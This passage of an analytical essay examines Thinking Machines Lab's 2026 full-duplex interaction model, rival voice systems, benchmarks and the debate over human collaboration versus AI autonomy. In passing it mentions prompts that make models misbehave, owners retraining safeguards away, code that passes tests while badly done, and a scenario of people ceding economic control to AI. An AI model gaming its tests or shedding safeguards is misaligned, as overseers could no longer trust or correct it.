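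Connecting the fast and slow models has become a problem in its own right. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when a fast model keeps talking while slower ones work in the background. In one example, a user asks for a small game and a plan for snacks, then says "make it sixty dollars". The system may change the game instead of the snack plan. It may also carry out a plan the user has since corrected, or present a first draft after the user has asked for something else. These mistakes can happen even when every model processes the speech correctly and reasons well, because only the fast model keeps track of the conversation while the slow ones work on their tasks.

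Wang and colleagues' remedy is partly hand-built. The software keeps a numbered record of every version of every task. A model chooses which task the user's remark refers to, and ordinary code checks that its version is still current before anything changes. When they replaced an existing coordination system with theirs and kept the same fast and slow models, the number of successful *τ-Voice* tasks rose from 29 to 192 out of 278.

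The improvement looks larger because the starting point was very low. Yet on version 3 of Full-Duplex-Bench, which requires models to use tools during a conversation, the same software with an open 9-billion-parameter model completed 69% of tasks. Thinking Machines Lab had reported 68% for its 276-billion-parameter model. The two teams ran their own tests with different background models, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. But a small model with good hand-built coordination apparently did about as well as a much larger one that the lab had trained for interaction.

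Wang and colleagues used a full-duplex model for the conversation itself, as the lab recommends, so their results don't show that a simple voice activity detector is good enough. The results do count against the broader claim that interactivity has to be part of the model to improve along with intelligence. When a person corrects long-running background work, as in the lab's argument about jobs, much of the interactivity depends on keeping good records.

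### What the launch benchmarks measure

The lab's tests mostly measure timing. The lab's model had its largest lead on version 1.5 of FD-bench, where the user's side is a recording, so a clumsy reply can't confuse or annoy anyone. Version 3 is closer to work. The lab's model completed 68% of tasks on it, against 58% for the best rival, but the set has only 100 conversations, so the lead is about ten of them.

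The lab's lead on its video tests, such as counting exercise repetitions aloud, reflects a real difference in ability, but the lab chose tasks that rival systems were not built to attempt. None of these benchmarks involves a person doing any of the work.

Goedecke was also unimpressed by some of the demonstrations. Full-duplex models in general can do live translation, for example, and the lab's post names several earlier ones, including Moshi and PersonaPlex. Goedecke considered the model's size the biggest technical achievement, estimating that it has 40 times as many parameters as Moshi in total and about twice as many in use at once. Goedecke saw video as the other real advance, because people rely so much on facial expressions when they talk. Sellen's review gives some reason to doubt that video will matter much for practical tasks.

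Independent researchers have since built harder tests. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *DuplexAct* that existing benchmarks, including the ones the lab used, record whether a model acts, but not whether it succeeds. A model that says "uh huh" at suitable moments gets credit even if its next remark shows it wasn't following. Dong and colleagues therefore score each action twice, once for timing and once for whether the model's later behaviour is consistent with it. More than half of their 4,691 test cases come from recordings of real conversations, including meetings and interviews.

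They tested 14 models in October, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but not the lab's. The models did much better at some actions than others and were weak at following through. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), released a month later, extends this kind of testing to models that watch as well as listen, and its simulated users can respond to what the model does.

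## Was this a critique of OpenAI's approach to voice?

The Decoder was half right when it wrote, in its headline on Thinking Machines Lab's model preview in May, that the lab "argues interactivity is what OpenAI gets wrong about voice". The lab did object to how commercial voice systems take turns, and OpenAI sold one of the best known. But Google's worked in much the same way, and the lab's complaint about autonomy had little to do with voice.

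In the article itself, The Decoder applied the criticism of dialogue harnesses to both GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live, and gave the lab's test results against both companies. It explained how the model divides time into 200-millisecond slices, but didn't mention the lab's views on how people should work with agents, including its argument that AI labs overvalue autonomy and its claim that users can't specify everything in advance.

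In the original post, Thinking Machines Lab attributes the preference for autonomy to AI labs in general, and the model card it quotes there is Anthropic's. The only OpenAI product it names in that part of the post is GPT-Realtime-Translate, a live translator that OpenAI had released four days earlier. In a note, the lab says its criticism is of general-purpose commercial models, not small or specialised ones such as Moshi and GPT-Realtime-Translate. OpenAI's other voice models appear in the benchmark results, next to Google's.

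The Decoder still had reasons to single out OpenAI. Murati and other founders had worked there, and OpenAI's newest voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, was four days old. Murati had also talked mostly about conversation on launch day.

### How GPT-Realtime-2 knew when to answer

GPT-Realtime-2 processed speech directly, without needing a transcript, but normally only after a separate component had decided that the user was done speaking. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two ways of deciding this. The default is to listen for silence. The developer sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech and how long a silence must last to end the turn, which is half a second in OpenAI's example.

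Suppose a manager says "Sales fell in the north", stops for 0.7 seconds to think, and adds "because we moved Leeds to another region". With the half-second setting, the detector ends the turn during the pause, and the model starts explaining a fall that only reflects a change of boundaries. A one-second setting would let the manager finish, but it would also delay all the other answers.

The alternative is a classifier that estimates from the user's words whether they have finished. If the user trails off with "um", the system waits longer. It waits less after a definite statement, and "Sales fell in the north" sounds complete, so it might still cut the manager off. Developers can adjust how long the system waits or turn automatic detection off.

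The same mechanism explains why such a system answers "Sure thing!" and then never counts the push-ups. According to OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, another page for developers, the default detector uses volume to detect speech, and the model responds when speech ends. A user who exercises in silence starts no new turn, so nothing prompts the model to speak again. The more sophisticated detector doesn't help, because it also relies on the user speaking.

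OpenAI does offer a timer that makes the model speak after a long silence. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* gives the example "Are you still there?", which would not suit a user who wants their push-ups counted. A developer could write separate software to watch the camera and prompt the model after each repetition, but that software would then be doing the counting instead of the model.

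Google's system had the same weakness, so there was no technical reason to single out OpenAI. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model that the lab tested, lists automatic voice activity detection as the default. When the detector registers an interruption, the system cancels the rest of the reply and any pending tool calls. The model also receives at most one video frame a second, so it could easily miss a quick push-up. Google was further behind than OpenAI in one respect, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live couldn't start answering until a tool had returned its result, while GPT-Realtime-2 could tell the user it was checking their calendar and carry on talking.

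### What OpenAI was trying to build

OpenAI had other priorities for GPT-Realtime-2. It wrote that useful voice products take "more than fast turn-taking or a natural-sounding voice". *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) emphasizes keeping track of context, coping when a request changes, and using tools during the conversation. OpenAI quadrupled the amount of conversation the model could hold, to 128,000 tokens, and let developers choose among five levels of reasoning.

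GPT-Realtime-2's scores fit those priorities. On Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning about spoken questions, it scored 96.6%, up 15.2 points from its predecessor and just ahead of the lab's model, as handyai reported in *Model Drop*. It also beat the lab's model on Audio MultiChallenge, improving from 34.7% to 48.5%. But The Decoder puts its response time at 1.18 seconds at best, about three times that of the lab's model, and the extra reasoning behind the higher scores makes it slower still.

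One of OpenAI's examples suggests a deeper disagreement with Thinking Machines. The property company Zillow was building an assistant that could take a spoken request to find affordable homes, avoid busy streets and book a tour for Saturday. The buyer states all the requirements at the start, and the system then works to meet them on its own. Smoother turn-taking would hardly change this design, but Thinking Machines' premise that instructions are incomplete might, since a buyer may not discover until the third viewing that they want a sunny garden.

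### OpenAI removes the turn detector

On 8 July OpenAI released GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time, and made it the voice of ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), criticised the company's earlier systems much as the lab had. Those systems judged the end of a turn by silence, so a brief pause or background noise could make the model interrupt, and the back-and-forth felt rigid. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder work to another model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime. This is close to the lab's design, which also uses a background model.

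OpenAI came to share the lab's diagnosis of turn-based voice, but it probably didn't need the lab to persuade it. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes six months of engineering at OpenAI up to the start of August, so the work began around February, three months before the lab's announcement.

The new system keeps some turn-taking because ChatGPT still displays a conversation as separate messages, and parts of OpenAI's safety and analytics software still rely on them. A server works out who was speaking when, treats the newest message as provisional, and decides whether an "mm hmm" should be its own message, all without delaying the voice model.

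Uberti and Malkani also explain how OpenAI keeps long calls going. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can hold, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a condensed version of the conversation. The first copy keeps talking until the second is ready to take over. Thinking Machines' model still had trouble with long sessions in May.

In September OpenAI offered GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, a later version of the turn-based model. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. Another customer deleted 23,000 lines of code after replacing a chain of separate speech components. OpenAI chose these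 results to sell the new model and had an incentive to make the old approach look bad, but they are what one would expect if Thinking Machines was right about dialogue harnesses.

Full duplex hasn't entirely solved the "Sure thing!" problem, however. Some developers found that GPT-Live-1 would confirm a request aloud and then fail to pass it to the background model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. OpenAI made an improved version, GPT-Live-1.1, available to developers in November.

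### Google's slower change

Google released Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September. NewsBricks reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking Debuts With Advanced Voice* that it can use tools in the background while it talks. But Google kept automatic voice activity detection as the default, and an interruption still cancelled the reply.

Gemini 4 Live followed on 2 December. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* gives an initial delay of 0.39 seconds, down from over a second. That is almost exactly the lab's figure from May, though the two companies may not have measured the same thing.

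The more interesting change is an optional setting, still in preview, that lets the model watch a camera or a screen and speak up when the scene changes. Aira, whose app connects blind people with human interpreters over live video, is testing a prototype that calls out new details as they come into view. Google reports that Gemini 4 Live has the best published score of any comparable system on ProactiveVideoQA, one of the benchmarks the lab adapted for its launch. The two versions of the benchmark may differ too much for their scores to be comparable, but the lab can no longer assume that rival models will stay silent when a scene changes.

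OpenAI's general voice model clearly listens while it speaks, but it is uncertain whether Google's Gemini 4 Live does. Google hasn't described it as full-duplex or explained in the announcement how it decides that a speaker has finished. Google's translation model does have to talk while somebody else is still speaking, but Thinking Machines had already made an exception for specialised models of that kind.

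### Could the larger labs simply follow?

In May, Semafor predicted that the top labs "can just follow with a similar offering". The prediction was good on capability and speed. OpenAI put full-duplex voice into ChatGPT 58 days after Thinking Machines' post, when more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. But OpenAI had apparently started first, so it looks more as if the two companies reached a similar design separately than as if OpenAI followed.

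GPT-Live was also not quite the same offering. It launched without video or screen sharing, and OpenAI sent users who wanted those features back to its older voice modes. The new model therefore couldn't have watched anyone do push-ups. Google came closer to that ability in December, nearly seven months after the lab's preview. That lead gives a small company time to find customers, but it doesn't suggest the larger labs were unable to catch up.

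OpenAI's size has not put it ahead of everyone in voice, either. Diario TI reported that GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Phonic 1 at 87.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9. The comparison did not include Google's models. Semafor doubted whether Thinking Machines could offer something different enough to win users from its rivals, and full-duplex voice alone is no longer enough to distinguish it.

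### Live voice with an autonomous agent behind it

A company can adopt full-duplex voice and still put autonomy first, as OpenAI seems to have done. It kept working towards its automated AI researcher after GPT-Live came out, and it hopes GPT-Live will let people use voice for longer and more agentic work.

OpenAI's sample code for developers shows how easily live conversation and autonomous work can be combined. It connects GPT-Live-1 to the coding agent Codex and sets Codex never to ask for approval, though Codex can read the files but not change them, so there is little to approve. The user asks a question aloud, Codex searches the code by itself, and the user hears the answer in two short sentences. The conversation may be as live as Thinking Machines wants, but the user takes no part in the search. The lab's own design hands work over in much the same way, so this arrangement alone doesn't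 show what a company values most.

Voice can also involve people more in the work. In Google's coding tool, Antigravity, programmers can use Gemini 4 Live to hear how their agents are progressing, interrupt them to change direction and approve routine steps aloud. High-impact actions still need a click. This puts a person in the loop in Thinking Machines' sense, whether or not the model is full-duplex. Uberti and Malkani mention that OpenAI's desktop app also lets people coordinate agents by voice.

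The lab could therefore be right about turn-based voice and wrong about autonomy, or the reverse. OpenAI's decision to drop the turn detector supports the criticism of turn-based voice, but it is not evidence about whether people should stay involved while an agent works.

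## What wider case did the lab go on to make, and who disagrees?

In May, Thinking Machines Lab argued that keeping people involved would make the work better. By July it was also arguing that people are in danger if AI can do without them. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, and the two partly conflict.

### Murati in June

Mira Murati began to widen the case in early June, speaking at Bloomberg Tech, a conference in San Francisco. Observer reported that she wanted AI systems that were "more like a tandem bike" than ones that advance by themselves and leave civilization behind.

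The transcript in CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026) is more measured. Murati called autonomy "a very important part" of AI and accepted that developing AI autonomously is quite a fast way to advance it, because it avoids most of the messiness of real life. That concession was not in the May post. If collaboration is slower, a lab that chooses it needs a reason that justifies the delay.

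Murati offered two arguments. One was that AI could be a "tool for thought", as writing and numerals were. Multiplying in Roman numerals is laborious, but a child can do it with modern numerals, which also opened up whole areas of mathematics. The idea is attractive, but it doesn't favour collaboration over autonomy as clearly as Murati suggests, because a pocket calculator does the multiplication by itself and still frees people to think about something else.

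The other reason was that decisions about AI shouldn't depend on one person. Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive during its 2023 board crisis, said that too much discussion of AI is about its leaders' character. She argued that well-meaning people also misjudge things, and that the public needs enough knowledge and good enough tools to judge AI for itself.

### The July essay, step by step

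The lab set out its full case on 10 July in "The Future Worth Building Is Human". It objects that a handful of developers train most AI and then freeze it, so the AI learns little from the people who use it. The lab wants AI systems to be as varied as their users, and it wants users to own them and keep training them.

The lab thinks a machine should do alone whatever it can do reliably, but should also invite feedback at the right times. This position is more moderate than the May post and easier to defend. It still depends on the May argument, since feedback is worth inviting only if the instruction left something out. But it weakens the case for live speech, because a model that asks at the right times can ask in writing. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' programming tests, three good written questions recovered most of what a vague request had lost.

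The lab also objects that METR's time horizon leaves out what people and AI can achieve together, which is true whether or not one accepts the May argument. It adds that an AI lab can't measure what they achieve together by itself, so each organisation must judge whether AI is helping it.

This is too lenient on the lab. Shao and colleagues compared collaborative agents with autonomous ones, and a company with $2 billion could do the same on a larger scale. It could pay a hundred analysts to produce reports with the interaction model, have the background model produce the same reports alone, and ask the people who needed the reports to grade them blind. Customers can tell whether a report was useful, but not how good it would have been if the AI had worked alone.

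The essay's political argument begins with the claim that companies and governments have a reason to look after people because they depend on what people produce. If AI did most of the valuable work with little human input, the lab argues, companies and governments would lose that reason and care mainly about keeping their own position. The lab cites *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future state funded by AI to present ones funded by oil. A government with oil money doesn't need a healthy, educated population to tax, and may not bother to create one.

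Norway is a counterexample. It grew rich on oil and still has good schools and hospitals, probably because it was already a well-run democracy when it found the oil. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom vote but no longer work. So institutions can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among relatives and neighbours who do work, and there has not yet been a country where hardly anyone's labour matters.

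This argument about power doesn't depend on the May argument and is in some tension with it. In May the lab held that most real work needs a person. If that stays true, companies will keep needing people and the danger won't arise.

The lab could answer that people are needed now but that developers might change this. It does warn against AI that "extracts a snapshot" of an organisation's knowledge and replaces it with a standard product. But if a snapshot is good enough to replace the staff, their knowledge can't be as hard to collect as the lab, borrowing from Hayek, says it is. Both views could be true if a snapshot were good enough to replace people for a few years but then became outdated, with nobody left who could renew it.

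The lab's closest example is Toyota, which kept its robots but in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production line so that the company's skills would keep growing. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that mastering a machine takes the knowledge and skill to teach it. This is a good reason for a company to keep some people who can do the work by hand, though it might not need many.

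### Many models with many owners

The last step in the argument concerns values. According to the essay, each AI lab uses its current flagship model to generate training data and a reward signal for the next one, so the model's character carries over and every user gets a model with the same character. The essay argues that this gives whoever controls the process a power that others will want to capture. Thinking Machines would rather have many models that compete and disagree, each trained in a different place to its owners' values.

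The lab insists that these values belong in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not just in a prompt. It thinks a prompt changes a model's surface behavior but leaves its deeper habits alone. If a prompt could change those habits too, attackers could use one to make the model misbehave. The lab cites "Guardian Angels", an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, for this point. One commenter on Hacker News thought Thinking Machines' whole essay echoed Branwen's in watered-down form.

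None of this depends on the May argument. A bank could train a model to its own values and then let it run all night unsupervised, and a model that one company controls and everybody uses might still be a wonderful collaborator. Customers may well want to own a model without working alongside it, or the reverse.

An owner who can reshape a model can also train its safeguards away. The lab admits this danger, quoting John von Neumann's 1955 remark that nobody can separate the lions from the lambs in technology, and promises research on safer models that people can still own. The problem became more pressing in the autumn, when frontier AI systems found critical vulnerabilities in the internet's core infrastructure, as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* describes. An owner who wants to attack somebody else's network could retrain a model to help, without needing a prompt that gets around its safeguards.

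In this part of the essay, "people" also tends to mean organisations. A company that owns its model chooses the model's values, and its employees may have no more say than before. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, a Tinker customer, uses the tool to improve AI performance on financial tasks, according to Fortune. Training a model on what a firm's best analysts know keeps that knowledge out of another company's standard product, but the firm could still employ fewer analysts afterwards.

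Few people seem to have replied to the essay directly. DBx (2026), on the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek, quoted the lab's passage on central planning and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. This agrees with the lab but does little to support its case for human involvement, because a company run entirely by AI would still buy and sell at market prices, against competitors with different knowledge. Hayek's argument is a reason to want many companies, but it leaves open how many people should work in them.

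### Others who want AI to work with people

The start-up Humans& made a similar case first. *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that it raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in January 2026, when it was about three months old. Its founders came from Anthropic, xAI and Google. One of them, Andi Peng, had left Anthropic partly over whether AI should work autonomously or with people. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority* quotes Peng as saying that Anthropic trained its model to work autonomously and loved to point out how many hours it had kept going, whereas "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

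Peng's testimony as a former insider is better evidence than a citation of METR for the lab's claim about what AI companies value, though Peng had a rival company to promote. Humans& proposes a different remedy. It wants to help people work with one another, through software that its founders compare to an AI version of an instant messaging app. Messaging is usually turn-based, so the two well-funded companies both object to autonomy but disagree about whether the answer is live conversation.

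They agree more closely about variety among people. Six months before the lab's essay, tsor13 (2026), a researcher who joined Humans&, wrote in *On joining humans&* that differences between people are "a feature, not a bug", and that developers should build AI explicitly to support those differences.

Others have reached the lab's political conclusion without its premises about work. Six days after the essay, an AI safety researcher argued in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that no single party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, however good its intentions. The researcher doesn't mention the lab and acknowledges a difficulty that the lab doesn't address. Intelligence has grown with computing power, data and electricity, which favours whoever can afford the largest data centres. Personal computers ended the mainframe's dominance because they were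 small and cheap, but AI has been getting bigger and more expensive. Catalini, in *Intelligence wants to be free*, also wants many suppliers, but mainly because government approval could become a way to pick winners and keep competitors out.

Economists had made the argument about power and work before Thinking Machines existed. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that workers lose economic and political bargaining power when machines can replace them, but can insist on a share of the gains when machines make them more productive. He also thought that extending what people can do creates more value than copying it. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, he reasoned, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but none of the later inventions that make modern life comfortable.

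Brynjolfsson attributes the emphasis on replacing people to incentives, including American taxes that fall more heavily on labour than on capital. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made the same complaint in "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" (2023). They proposed taxing the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than equipment and software, and spending public money on research into technology that complements people. If they are right, a better interface will have a limited effect, because companies that save money by replacing staff will still want to do so.

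AI can also complement workers without keeping them in the loop. Suppose a system diagnoses a faulty heat pump by itself and tells an electrician what to replace. The electrician can take on harder jobs and perhaps charge more for them, but never corrects the system while it is working. The economists would count that as a success, although the lab would call the system an autonomous agent.

### Is full automation coming anyway?

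Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to automate all work, takes the opposite view. It sees large potential gains, since employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year in wages. In "The Future of AI Is Already Written" (2025), its founders argue that societies have little control over which technologies appear, because inventors have often developed the same thing independently once its ingredients existed. They argue that a competitor that automates completely will overtake any country or company that limits AI to assisting people, so the choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

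Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers, so its forecast suits its business, just as the lab's philosophy suits Tinker. The history of simultaneous invention is good evidence that a useful technology is hard to prevent, but weaker evidence that everyone will use it in the same way. For example, France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Mechanize could answer that a country can live with more expensive electricity, but would fall too far behind to keep resisting automation if its rivals had automated everything.

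That answer depends on human involvement having become purely a hindrance. Dean Ball considers this case in "The Silent Consensus", which was published on OpenAI's site as a personal view. Zvi, in *AI #195*, describes Ball as against handing off the future to AIs. Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than human competitors do, even when those competitors also use AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have every reason to hand control to the AI. If that happens everywhere, Ball concludes, competition will drive people to give up control of the economy without anyone having decided that they should.

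Ball wants to avoid this outcome as much as Thinking Machines does, but the thought experiment is a problem for the lab's strategy, because a product that invites people to participate can't protect them once their participation makes a company uncompetitive. Protecting them would require changing the conditions of competition, for example through the taxes Acemoglu and colleagues propose or a law that reserves certain decisions for people.

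The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger partner are some evidence for Ball's view, though they come mostly from tasks with a known right answer. *All Watched Over* argues that the rest of the economy exists to supply what people value, and that people value many things because of how other people value them. An AI company still has to find out what its customers want, but employees don't necessarily have to tell it, since it could learn that from sales.

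### Is it just marketing?

As a small lab, Thinking Machines has commercial reasons to say that the leading labs are going the wrong way, especially since it has to stand out from them, as Semafor noted. In July, a Hacker News commenter suggested that the company chose its name first and then "pivoted ideologically" to stand out, since "Thinking Machines" sounds like a plan to replace human thought.

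The founding statement promised collaboration over a year before the lab had a model to promote, so the timing doesn't fit a pivot. The lab does have a commercial interest in the argument, which it acknowledges. It writes that a company selling one model to everybody gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, whereas Thinking Machines gains when its customers make the most of their differences. The claim about Thinking Machines is plausible, since the company earns its revenue from customisation. The claim about its competitors is a serious accusation, and the essay contains no evidence for it.

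Everyone in this debate with something to sell has an interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to check their arguments. But that interest is not evidence about whether a person improves the sales report.

### If a model can guess what you want

The most serious objection comes from the lab's own description of a good collaborator. The lab writes that the best ones "anticipate". They learn what someone wants, provide it before being asked, and earn "over time the right to act on their behalf". A model that did this well would rarely need to be corrected while it worked, so if Thinking Machines succeeds, its users will spend less time in the loop.

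So far, models can predict people only roughly. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a large social survey as that person. The models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, the models get about 68% right. The models also had an interview to work from, chose from a fixed set of replies, and were predicting general attitudes. It may be harder to predict what a manager wants from a particular chart. In Hayati and colleagues' study, GPT-6 was poor at predicting which of its contributions professionals would reject.

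Better predictions face two practical problems. A model does better the more it knows about someone, but HumanLM's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* points out that this knowledge is often incomplete because people keep things private or have only just started using a service. Developers also rely on simulated users, since records of real ones are expensive to collect. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, object that these simulated users are cooperative and much alike, whereas real people can be unclear, impatient or unwilling to share information. A model trained on them would learn to anticipate people who are easier to please than real users often are.

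These are limits of present methods, so it would be unwise to base the case for human involvement on them. An assistant that had worked with one manager for two years would have seen hundreds of accepted and rejected drafts. It could learn that this manager always forgets to mention changes to the regions, and check for them. It could also learn which charts the manager likes without anyone describing the preference. Learning from past drafts would cover much of what people forget to say and some of what they can't describe.

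Better guesses don't necessarily reduce the number of corrections. Suppose one model guesses wrong on 15 choices in every 100, and a later one on only 3. If the manager gives the later model ten times as much work, it will make 30 wrong choices where the first made 15. The manager would correct a much smaller share of the work but make twice as many corrections.

A manager's opinion is hardest to predict when they don't have one until they see a draft, as with the returned goods. A very good model might still predict their reaction to a draft and revise it accordingly. But past behaviour is a poor guide in new circumstances, and people who no longer do the work may stop forming the opinions the model needs to learn. The lab's worry about knowledge going stale is most convincing here.

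Even if an agent correctly predicted which regional office the manager would close, the people who work there would probably still want a person to make the decision, someone who could hear their objections and answer for it. This reason to keep a person involved doesn't depend on the quality of the work, and it fits the July argument better than the May one. But the company would have to be willing to wait for the manager's decision, even though the outcome would be the same if the forecast is right.

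## Have the lab's own models followed its argument?

Thinking Machines Lab released four general-purpose models between May and early December 2026, but apparently no interaction model. In May it had promised a limited preview of the interaction model within months, and a wider release and larger versions before the end of the year.

On 10 November the menu on Thinking Machines Lab's website listed Tinker and Inkling, the lab's family of general models, but no interaction model. The May announcement still described a research preview. Neither the lab nor the press seems to have reported a release by early December.

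The news sites TestingCatalog and SiliconANGLE both reported in May that some outsiders already had access, so a few may have had it all along. But a private trial wouldn't let anyone else check the lab's results.

VentureBeat quoted the lab as saying it wanted the limited preview "to collect feedback". The delay is therefore awkward for a company that thinks feedback along the way produces better results, though a launch that slips from December into spring would not be unusual. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google already had live voice products in use and could learn from what people did with them.

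### Grants for outside researchers

Applications for the lab's interactivity grants closed in June, but the lab doesn't seem to have announced any recipients. Research that began in the summer probably wouldn't have produced results by December, but the lab could have named the recipients by then.

Thinking Machines Lab asked for ways to train agents to accept live direction during long tasks, and for tests of whether they do. For example, a researcher might train an agent to report each assumption before building on it, so that a manager could notice the agent was using last year's regional boundaries before it made the charts.

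Ten grants of $125,000 each, including Tinker credit, would cost $1.25 million, about 0.06% of the $2 billion investors put into the company in 2025. That is too little to show how much the lab cares about the problem, since its own research must cost far more.

### Inkling, a model for other people to change

The lab's models of 2026 differ a good deal in size and in what the lab emphasised when it announced them:

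| Model | Announced | Parameters, total (in use at a time) | What the lab emphasised |
|---|---|---:|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 11 May | 276 billion (12 billion) | Live interaction |
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion (41 billion) | Breadth and customisation |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion (12 billion) | Matching Inkling at a quarter of the size |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion (17 billion) | Long autonomous work |
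| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion (3.4 billion) | Strong coding on a laptop |

Inkling came out five days after the July essay and fits it well. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) concedes that the model isn't the strongest available and recommends it as a base for customisation. Its weights are open, so anyone can download it and train it further. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported that the lab was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The lab doesn't plan to make money from Inkling itself, according to Fortune, but people who want to adapt the model may well pay for Tinker.

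The final phase of Inkling's training fits the July essay less well. As Axios noted, the lab used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The essay argues that a model passes its character to the next model through the training data it generates. If that is right, Inkling's new owners start with a little of Kimi's character and have to train it out if they don't like it.

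The lab's demonstration of customisation also fits poorly with its case for collaboration, because the model worked autonomously once a person had chosen the goal. Staff asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling drafted the plan, wrote the test and the training examples, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. It worked because the goal takes one sentence to state and a computer can check the result. A small law firm that wanted a model to write in its house style would find it harder to hand over the job like this.

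Inkling takes in text, images and audio, but Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists text as its only output. It can process a recorded meeting, preferably one of no more than 20 minutes, but it can't produce speech by itself. It scored 56.6% on a test called Audio MC. If that is the Audio MultiChallenge from May, Inkling beat the interaction model's 43.4%, but it didn't have to respond every fifth of a second as the interaction model did.

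The model card covers reasoning, coding, tool use, factual knowledge, chat, images, audio and safety. Its results table includes no test of when a model should speak or how well it works with a person on a shared job. The safety work did involve longer conversations, in which outside testers looked for problems such as flattery and emotional dependence. Thinking Machines also warns that Inkling may get worse in long conversations. It describes this weakness as common to such models, but the weakness matters more for a lab that wants people to keep clarifying what they want.

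Inkling does have one feature that helps people who sit with it while it works. They can set how much it thinks before it answers, trading quality for speed. That might have satisfied the users who, according to Anthropic's model card, found Anthropic's model too slow.

### What two more weeks of coding did

Inkling-Small and TML-Interaction-Small have the same number of total parameters and the same number of active parameters. They probably share a design, but the matching counts don't show that the lab built one from the other.

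The lab trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly by having it learn from Inkling, then added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding work with tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the finished model passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues on which Inkling had scored 77.6%. On τ³-Banking, a customer service test, it scored 15.5% to Inkling's 23.7%, so its better coding didn't carry over to customer service. The extra training may not be the cause of the lower score, because smaller models also store less knowledge, and the lab says Inkling is still ahead in knowledge.

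Users can chat with Inkling-Small by voice on the lab's site, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) offers a demonstration in which people talk to the model and show it images in real time. If Inkling-Small only writes text, as Inkling does, the demonstration needs a separate component to speak its answers. The demonstration would then be a dialogue harness, the kind of system the lab wanted to replace. Still, an outside company could build it without waiting for the lab, which is a point in favour of open weights.

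### The second generation works alone

The emphasis changed with Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes the model as better than the first generation at everything, "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". The lab trained it with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks in several agent harnesses. Some of the reward came from tests of the finished code. On many tasks, a second AI agent also graded the model's approach, since code can pass its tests and still be badly done.

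One of the lab's benchmarks, PMPP-Hard, gives an agent ten hours to speed up the small programs that run on graphics chips. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of 69 tasks over four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1%, second to DeepSeek's 77.0% among the five models in the lab's table. Like METR's time horizon, these tests don't measure what people and AI can achieve together.

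Thinking Machines says the model is easier to use than Inkling, and that it follows instructions better, considers changes carefully and checks its work without being asked. Anyone who has had to find an agent's mistakes would welcome these improvements, but they are mostly qualities that let a model work with little supervision. The lab also tried early versions, named Fledge-Alpha, in the coding agent OpenCode to see how they did on real programming work.

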